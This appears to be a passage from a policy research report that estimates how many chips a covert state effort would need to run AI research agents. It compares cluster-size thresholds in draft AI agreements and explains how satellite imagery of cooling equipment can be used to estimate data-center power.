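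The number of agents gives another comparison. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to 1.9 agents running around the clock. One or two GB300s for 1.9 agents is about one agent per chip, at the low end of the one to five implied by Li and Bye. This comparison is rough because it divides the median researcher's spending by the average running time, and average spending is probably well above the median. In August, the median was about $600 a day, but OpenAI reported that one in ten researchers used more than $7,000.

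Spending quadrupled in the roughly two months between those two medians, so a figure like this quickly goes out of date. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds the same pace. The growth reflects how much work people hand to agents, so it doesn't mean each agent needs more hardware. But it does suggest that a covert project modeled on a leading laboratory would want many more agents in 2027 than in 2026.

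### How many researchers the agents are worth

A simple conversion multiplies the agents' working hours by their speed and their success rate:

researchers = agents × 4.2 × speed relative to a person × share of tasks completed.

OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The second figure was 13% in March. If the agents work at human speed, 10,000 of them are equivalent to about 15,000 to 19,000 researchers.

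There is some evidence that AI agents do research faster than people. IFP, an American think tank, describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. If that fourfold advantage held across all research, 10,000 agents would be worth up to 80,000 people, but one project with a clear numerical score is weak evidence that it does.

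Even the lower figures are probably much too high. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they tend to pick those that agents do well. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so better task selection may explain part of the rise in success. Of the shorter tasks, 54% failed, and someone has to find out which ones. OpenAI also reports that in the six months to July, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

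A more cautious estimate comes from an OpenAI survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would trade 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. At that rate, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so the agents add the equivalent of two-thirds of a person per researcher. Since each researcher runs 5.7 agent-workdays a day, one agent-workday is worth about 12% of a researcher's workday. By this measure, 10,000 agents running nonstop are worth about 5,000 researchers. The survey question was hypothetical, and the respondents work with agents that their own company sells, but their answers, unlike the success rates, should account for the time lost to failures and bad code.

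At OpenAI's ratio, though, 10,000 agents running around the clock have more than 5,000 people directing them. A covert project might have only a few hundred. With 500 people, it would run 20 agents per person, about ten times OpenAI's ratio, and each agent would get much less supervision. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, even now. For GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, the researchers interviewed also credited people with the ideas they discussed. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the need for human direction may be shrinking.

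### Why more copies add less and less

Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours to produce OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can lead to infinite speeds. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or the number of hours 440 people work in a year. If the agents' model needed about as much computing power as today's best public models, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could supply the same number of agent-hours in two to nine days.

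Mathematics suits large groups of agents unusually well because they can try many approaches at once, a computer can check a formal proof, and nobody has to train a model to see whether an idea works. Checking can still be a burden. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October, then the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

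The parts of AI research that agents can't speed up soon limit the pace of the whole. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their usual pace, research would go five times faster, and adding more agents wouldn't speed it up further. Copies of one model are also likely to have similar ideas, so the thousandth copy will often repeat what another has tried. Agents also need compute to test their ideas, and more agents would have to share the same supply.

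Measurements of the overall pace fit this picture. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's agents work several times as many hours as its human staff. If Anthropic's researchers run roughly as many agents as OpenAI's do, a near doubling is a modest return.

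When hardware has diminishing returns, as in the earlier rule with *a* below 1, doubling a cluster less than doubles the research it produces. A state that shrinks its hidden cluster to avoid detection therefore loses a smaller share of its research than of its chips. This makes small clusters more dangerous than they would be if research scaled in proportion to chips.

### Growth in the number of agents that chips can run

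The world's capacity to run agents is growing faster than its computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Newer chips account for much of this gain, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI built the index used in the estimate because gains in running models can be much larger than gains in arithmetic speed.

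A covert project that diverted a fixed share of the world's chips could run 4.6 times as many agents as one that diverted the same share a year earlier. If both projects diverted the same amount of computing power instead, the later one could run 1.8 times as many. Once an agreement cut off the supply of new chips, gains from hardware would stop, but better software and smaller models could still let the project run more agents on the chips it had.

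## The hardware needed for the agents' experiments

Research agents need compute for experiments to find out which of their ideas work, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Some of these experiments need a large training run, because a change that helps a small model may do little for a big one.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. If it used 60,000 chips for 120 days, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need two years to do one run of that size. In one year, the cluster could do about 50 runs a hundredth as large, or 500 runs a thousandth as large. The number of chips a covert effort needs therefore depends on how much its agents can learn from small runs.

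### How laboratories divide their compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports about investor documents. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price for an H100, $5 billion would rent about 285,000 H100s for a year.

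These figures are already old. OpenAI's research and development compute was on course to cost about $9 billion in 2025, and it has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, by Epoch AI's count. It is less clear how much of that will go to research. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that laboratories publish the split. Their sample disclosure, which uses made-up numbers to show the format, has 64% of compute going to research that makes models more capable and 19% to serving customers.

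Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final training runs took 23% of MiniMax's spending on research and development compute and 12% of Z.ai's, compared with about 10% of OpenAI's. All three companies therefore spent most of their research and development compute budgets on finding out what to train.

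The totals matter more for a covert effort. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million, enough to rent only about 8,000 and 12,000 H100s at $2 an hour. Z.ai's figure leaves out hardware it owns. A cluster of roughly 10,000 chips can therefore support a whole company's AI research, at least if it is following others. Followers can skip many experiments because they know what has worked elsewhere. They can also distill other companies' models, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. A covert effort could follow the declared frontier in the same way, but to get ahead of it, the effort would have to run new experiments itself.

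### Trading experiments for labor

Economists describe this kind of problem with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let *C* be the covert effort's experiment compute and *L* its research labor, each as a multiple of what a rival has. If the two inputs have equal weights, then

output = (½*C*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ,

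and an output of 1 means the effort does as much research as the rival. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*.

Suppose the covert effort has 1% of the rival's compute and 100 times its labor:

- If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and output is 1/(½ × 100 + ½ × 0.01), or about 2% of the rival's.
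- If σ is 1, output equals the rival's.
- If σ is 2, then *r* is ½ and output is (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 10)², or about 25 times the rival's.

In the first case, even an infinite number of agents could not raise output above 2%, but doubling the compute would double output. In the last case, compute hardly matters, and the effort would produce 25 times as much as its rival even if it ran no experiments. That is hard to believe, so an elasticity of 2 probably can't hold when compute is extremely scarce, even if it holds near the mix that laboratories use today.

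The covert effort can also have a hundred times the rival's labor only if the rival makes little use of agents. Agents run on chips, so if both sides use them freely, an effort with 1% of the rival's chips has roughly 1% of its agents and produces roughly 1% of its output, whatever σ is. The example fits a situation where an agreement restricts automated research, and the rival complies and relies on people while the covert effort uses agents anyway.

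### Estimates from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changes when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If it goes up by more than 1% for each 1% rise in relative wages, σ is above 1.

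They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each company could run, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

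The results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper over the decade while frontier models became much larger. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they were buying raw compute, they were shifting toward something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies needed those experiments, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

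Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. When they calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, which would imply complements rather than substitutes. The data also end before agents were doing much research, and an agent may replace experiments more or less easily than a person does.

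In Whitfill and Wu's model, an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips is at least possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could eventually have caused the explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have examined an explosion of that kind, driven by software alone. Davidson has argued that a shortage of compute for experiments probably wouldn't prevent it. Whitfill and Wu summarize the case for weak bottlenecks by saying that researchers with more time to think can choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn what they need from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of frontier size predicts the result at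 full size, a laboratory can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-size test.

Skeptics reply that ideas eventually need a large-scale test. This argument now includes the recent speedup at Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress had nearly doubled. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli objects that if AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them more compute. After accounting for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

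Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The formula takes a middle position, with σ equal to 1. Under it, the effort with 1% of its rival's compute and 100 times the labor would produce about 1.6 times its rival's output.

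Whichever side is right about the Anthropic evidence, it doesn't establish what would happen in a hidden cluster, because Anthropic could add chips as its agents improved. A covert effort would mostly be unable to do that, and no leading laboratory has been in that position.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

Small experiments are less useful if the best ideas only show their value in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in past improvements to language models. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less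 than a tenfold gain. Even with generous estimates for those they didn't test, the total gain at small scale was under a hundredfold.

They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. Only two did. One came from switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The other came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. All the improvements together give a gain of about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, and these two account for 88% of it, counted in doublings. That fits the commenter's claim under *AI 2040* that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

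Besides gaining less from published algorithms, agents on a hidden cluster might fail to recognize a good idea, because a change that greatly helps large models can look modest in small ones. For example, OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 for dividing compute between model size and training data. It put too much into model size, partly because they had derived it from small models, and DeepMind researchers corrected it two years later.

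But the "small" training runs in this study are much smaller than those a hidden cluster could do. The hundredfold limit applies to runs of around 10^15 to 10^16 operations, which one H100 can finish in under half a minute. The large run of 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which 100 H100s could do in four days at 40% utilization. Even a cluster of a few hundred chips could have found and used every improvement in the study. It could not find or use any newer algorithm that works only at the scale of today's largest runs, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how many of those there are.

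The study also shows a way around the problem. Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters by measuring how fast the gap widened as the models grew. A covert project's agents could test new ideas the same way, but it would be harder for them because Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design had proved better. The study's figure for large models is also an extrapolation across many orders of magnitude, and the study leaves out reinforcement learning and other training that developers do after the main run, which has produced much of the recent progress.

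### Choosing better experiments

The case for weak bottlenecks depends on agents getting more out of each experiment than people do. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, a set of eight AI research tasks such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI model being tested chooses the experiments and draws the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every trial, does the programming. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks with the same coding agent and computing limit, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

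Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. Its average attempt cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If such efficiency multiplied a covert effort's compute, it would weaken even a strong bottleneck. In the example with σ at 0.5, it would raise the effort's output from 2% of the rival's to almost 5%. After one more year of doubling every three months, output would reach 73% of the rival's, if the rival still relied on people to choose its experiments.

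There are good reasons to doubt that projection. Jaffe and Sherburn measured time saved on one chip, where each experiment can build on the last. A project that finishes in half the time doesn't necessarily need only half as many chips, because running more experiments at once doesn't add rounds of learning. Their tasks also come with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though the drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks.

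The quality of the final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. None of the models' or experts' submissions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The models may be getting better at combining known methods well without getting much better at inventing new ones. That could be enough for a covert effort meant mainly to catch up.

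Extra thinking may be able to replace some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer while its experiments were running, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, for 53% more money. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Each attempt used at most about $100 of chip time, which made the extra thinking a large part of the total cost. If the same saving held for a $1 million experiment, the cost of the thinking would be negligible by comparison.

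### How large the whole effort must be

To turn these positions into numbers of chips, this section compares a covert effort with a rival that obeys the agreement and doesn't use agents. The rival has 1,000 human researchers and 1.5 million H100-equivalents for research. OpenAI's planned spending for 2026 would rent about 2.9 million H100s at $2 an hour, and the example assumes that a leading laboratory uses roughly half its compute for research. The covert effort has 10,000 agents running a top model, which are worth about 5,000 researchers by the more cautious of the earlier estimates. Running them takes 5,000 to 25,000 H100-equivalents.

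The table uses the substitution formula to find the experiment compute the covert effort would need to work at a tenth or half of the rival's pace, and then adds the agents' chips. If σ is 2, no experiments are necessary under the formula. For that case, the table instead assumes one chip for every ten agents, since many useful tests fit on a single chip.

| Position on bottlenecks | Experiment chips for a tenth of the pace | Experiment chips for half the pace | Total, with agents | Power |
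|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (σ = 2) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6,000–26,000 | 5–34 MW |
| Middle (σ = 1) | 3,000 | 75,000 | 8,000–100,000 | 6–130 MW |
| Strong (σ = 0.5) | 76,000 | 395,000 | 81,000–420,000 | 65–550 MW |

Chip counts are in H100-equivalents, each drawing 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts. Under the weak position, most of the chips run agents, so using weaker agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro on recent chips would cut the total to about 1,400.

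The table assumes that a laboratory with twice as many researchers and twice as many chips makes progress twice as fast. On that assumption, the strong position implies a cluster of 81,000 chips, a large industrial site, which would reassure a verifier. Whitfill and Wu allow for the possibility that progress less than doubles, because large groups duplicate each other's work. They raise total research effort to a power λ of at most 1, which plays the same role as *a* in the earlier rule for how the pace depends on chips. If λ is 0.5, the rival gains much less from its size, and a covert effort facing a strong bottleneck could reach a tenth of the rival's pace with only 7,500 chips for experiments. Including the chips that run its agents, it would need 12,500 to 33,000 chips, or 10 to 43 megawatts. Reaching half the rival's pace would still take about 200,000 chips.

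## Cluster sizes that draft agreements would require to be declared

An agreement can limit how many operations go into a training run, how fast a cluster is, or how much memory its chips have. Draft agreements most often limit training runs, but those limits do the least to restrain research agents.

### Why training limits miss research agents

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give numbers, and all four would ban training runs above a threshold between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Proposals for domestic law often use training FLOP too. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic adds that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then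 make more sense.

A limit on training does not stop a state from running agents it already has, and the agents' experiments can be small enough to fall below the limit. At 40% utilization, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete more than 12,000 runs a year, each just below 10^22 FLOP, the lowest training threshold in the four proposals. Inspectors could argue that a long series of related runs counts as one large run, but they would have to find the cluster first.

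A limit on a cluster's speed (in FLOP per second) or memory applies whatever the chips are doing, so it covers agents and experiments as well as training.

### The drafts compared

The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would require states to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sets out a third scheme in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. The United States also briefly had its own reporting rule, under President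 Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023.

| Proposal | Training run, in FLOP | Speed or memory limit | H100-equivalents | What happens above the speed or memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (monitoring), 10^24 (ban) | 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | Registration and monitoring |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower limit | 10^25 (license) | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | License |
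| *A Narrow Path*, upper limit | 10^27 (ban) | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | Ban |
| Keep the Future Human, lower limit | 10^25 (registration) | 10^18 FLOP/s, with fast links | 1,000 | Regular permission to keep computing |
| Keep the Future Human, upper limit | 10^27 (ban) | 10^20 FLOP/s for one AI system | 100,000 | Ban |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (reporting) | 10^20 operations/s, with fast links | 100,000 | Reporting |

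The speed limits for *A Narrow Path* are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. They list Aguirre's 10^20 as the same kind of limit as Miotti's 10^19, but Aguirre's text caps how fast one AI system may run, not how large a cluster may be, so a data center with 500,000 chips could legally serve thousands of unconnected customers. However, Aguirre counts all the computing behind an output, including the work of other AIs, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. By that definition, research agents that build on each other's results with little human help would probably count as one system. The cap would then restrict automated research directly, but only once a project had 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 40,000 to 200,000 agents running a top model.

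Aguirre's lower limit covers only chips with fast connections between them. Hardware above this limit needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Agents need fast links only among the chips that run each copy of the model, so a large population of agents could escape this rule. Aguirre also offers exemptions from strict legal liability for harm to AI that is weak, narrow or passive, and to models at least ten times below the caps, but these exemptions do not lift the caps.

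*A Narrow Path* would also ban AIs from improving other AIs. In an online discussion, its team explained that this ban covers only AI systems found through mathematical optimization, not software that people write. One commenter replied that this still seems to include nearly every useful AI system, such as ChatGPT. Another saw the plan's main weakness as its reliance on monitoring large data centers, which does not easily stop people from improving algorithms.

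The American rule applied to clusters that could do 10^20 operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. Few if any clusters were that large in 2023, so the rule burdened almost nobody. President Trump revoked the executive order that contained it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes the rule as evidence that governments can run such a reporting system, but notes that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if someone had a reason to lie.

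### MIRI's line at 16 H100s

Under MIRI's draft, states would have 120 days to find their clusters above the limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and states would update it at least every 90 days. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on the same job. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

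Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly to fit their limits on training. They calculate that a cluster of that size, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered owner could therefore do a run that should have been monitored, but would find a banned one impractical.

The drafters also wanted the limit of 16 H100s to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so someone would need roughly 50 to 160 home computers to reach the limit.

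The threshold would be lower than 16 chips if small clusters were easier to find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They concede that a threshold of 16 will be challenging, but would let the agreement's technical body reduce it to 8 if necessary. A note to *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, an earlier version of the draft, says that 16 is twice the number that MIRI's leaders called clearly safe in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

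The draft exempts safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from some of its limits on training, but the owner of a large enough cluster would still have to register it.

None of these reasons concerns research agents. Scher and colleagues write that AI able to substantially automate AI development would require controls on inference too, and that these would have to be more invasive. They hoped to halt progress before such AI existed, but it may already be too late for that, since OpenAI's agents now finish almost half of the shorter research tasks they are given. The draft agreement bans much AI research by law but lets registered data centers keep running existing models. Forbidden research by agents there could look like permitted use unless inspectors could see what the agents were working on.

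### Why MIRI added a memory limit

MIRI's original limit counted only computing speed. In MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), Robi Rahman pointed out that a state could secretly spread thousands of chips over many small sites, each below the limit, and train one model across all of them. The draft already banned this, but if inspectors found one site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Rahman proposed that the limit also cover any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The current draft includes this change.

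A cluster's owner can make up for low speed more easily than for too little memory. A job takes twice as long on a cluster that is half as fast, but a cluster can't efficiently run a model that doesn't fit in its memory. One common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store the parameter and several numbers used to update it. At that rate, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with about 80 billion parameters, not counting the memory for intermediate results. To train a larger model, the owner would have to split it between sites and send data over slow connections at every step, or move some of it to ordinary computer memory, which is much slower but doesn't count toward the limit.

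The change matters most for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Most chips under the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| GB300 (2025) | 288 GB | 6 | 4 |

If only the speed limit applied, an unregistered site could have 50 A100s with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model three times as large. Rahman estimates from a simulation that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on scattered hardware and requires five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so these figures are rough.

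Rahman designed the limit to stop training, but it also restricts how many agents can run. In the earlier example, the model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and each agent needs 5 gigabytes of stored data, so six GB300s would have room for about 145 agents and four for only 30. By the more cautious of the earlier estimates, 30 agents are worth about 15 researchers. A state could fit more agents by storing the weights in fewer bits, though the agents might then do worse work.

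Memory is also easier to check than network speed when someone buys chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) points out that nobody can enforce a limit on network speed at sale, because the buyer decides later how to connect the chips. Memory is listed on the specification sheet, although this helps only if the chips keep the memory they came with.

### How many sites each threshold would cover

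Nobody has published a count of the world's AI clusters by size, but a rough estimate is possible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Suppose that each is one H100-equivalent, that all of them are in clusters of between 16 and 1 million chips, and that clusters ten times smaller are ten times as common. Then

clusters above a threshold ≈ 1.8 million ÷ threshold.

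| Threshold, in H100-equivalents | Estimated clusters above it |
|---|---|
| 16 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 10,000 | 180 |
| 100,000 | Fewer than 20 |

The top two numbers are probably too high. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers of every kind that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the power of about 100 H100s, and most of those surely don't contain a hundred AI chips. Large companies own most of the 20.2 million chips and tend to keep them in large clusters. Applying the rule only to the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace to a particular company would give about 25,000 clusters above 16 and 4,000 above 100.

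Even 25,000 is a lot for inspectors. By comparison, the IAEA monitors about 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Their draft would reduce the work by having states gather chips into fewer sites, and small owners would use their own chips remotely. They consider this a mild burden because cloud customers already work this way. The burden would be heavier for a hospital that bought its own chips to keep patient records in the building.

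Universities would be a small share of the total. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 computing clusters at German universities, 15 of them built around graphics chips, the type that includes the H100. Germany has about 4% of the world economy, so if other countries have clusters in proportion to their economies, universities worldwide have roughly 400 clusters of that type and 2,000 of all types. Many would be too small to need registering, though the German count may miss clusters that belong to single departments. The memory limit is stricter than the speed limit for universities with old hardware. A laboratory could have six eight-chip A100 servers under the speed limit, but only two under the memory limit.

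### High or low

A limit of 16 chips looks far too strict if the concern is training. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would need about 2,500 years to do 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest known training run of 2025. The limit still looks strict if the concern is research agents. The smallest covert effort in the earlier estimates needed about 1,400 H100-equivalents, assuming weak bottlenecks and a model that takes little compute to run. A limit of 1,000 would cover that effort if all its chips were in one place. A limit of 10,000 would miss it, and a limit of 100,000 would miss most of the efforts that could reach a tenth of a rival's pace.

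The case for a limit below 1,000 chips therefore depends on two other concerns. A state could divide a large effort among many small sites, and algorithmic progress could reduce the number of chips an effort needs. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to train an AI to a given level fall by a factor of three each year. If the needs of a covert effort fell as quickly, one that required 1,400 chips would require only 16 about four years later. MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to slow that trend, but a low limit would give some protection if some research continued despite the ban.

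Baker and colleagues prefer a high threshold of at least thousands of chips, and suggest that starting at hundreds of thousands may be practical. They argue that a lower threshold could intrude on less powerful clusters and even consumer hardware, and would require more precise verification methods. Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement costs more as the threshold falls, because more people and organizations are able to break the rules.

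A low threshold could also make real cheating harder to recognize. If 25,000 clusters have to register and 2% of their owners forget or don't bother, 500 clusters will be undeclared for innocent reasons, and inspectors will keep finding some of them. A state caught with a secret cluster could then plausibly blame a careless company. With a threshold of 10,000 chips, almost nobody would fail to declare a cluster by accident, so finding even one undeclared cluster would be strong evidence of cheating.

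Scher and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold in stages as a possible compromise. States might have ten days to declare and centralize clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days for those above 10,000, with later deadlines for smaller clusters. Inspectors could start with the most important sites and improve their methods before looking for small ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would also give a state planning to cheat more time to hide its chips.

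## Finding data centers by satellite imagery and heat

A state can photograph another country from orbit without its permission, so satellites are a natural place to start looking for undeclared clusters. Companies sell images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters of ground or less, sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit. The chips are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment that powers and cools them.

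### Estimating power from fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The most useful is cooling equipment, which usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, form rows of plain boxes along the walls. A data center also nearly always has a substation, where power arrives from the grid. In the United States this is an open gray lot full of metal frames, while in China it is often a building with cables coming out.

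Epoch AI then estimates the site's power in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower, which evaporates water, gets rid of much more heat per fan than an air-cooled chiller does.
2. Count the units and their fans, and measure the fans and the floor space of each unit.
3. Convert these measurements into cooling capacity, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
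4. Divide the total by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is IT power, the power that the computing equipment can draw.
5. Multiply IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get the power of the whole facility.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

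Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its cooling model produced estimates between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those values. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outside fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

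Converting a site's megawatts to H100-equivalents requires knowing which chips it uses, which Epoch AI usually infers from who owns the site and when it opened. Computing speed per megawatt varies widely between chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, or 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents for the whole site, or 840 per megawatt. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, Tennessee, has almost 1,200 per megawatt. An inspector who found a hidden cluster but didn't know its owner could therefore estimate its power fairly well and still be wrong about its computing speed by a factor of two or more.

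### Checking a known site and searching a country

Epoch AI has applied this method to 96 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. The largest, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, has just over 1 gigawatt, and the smallest have less than 50 megawatts. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

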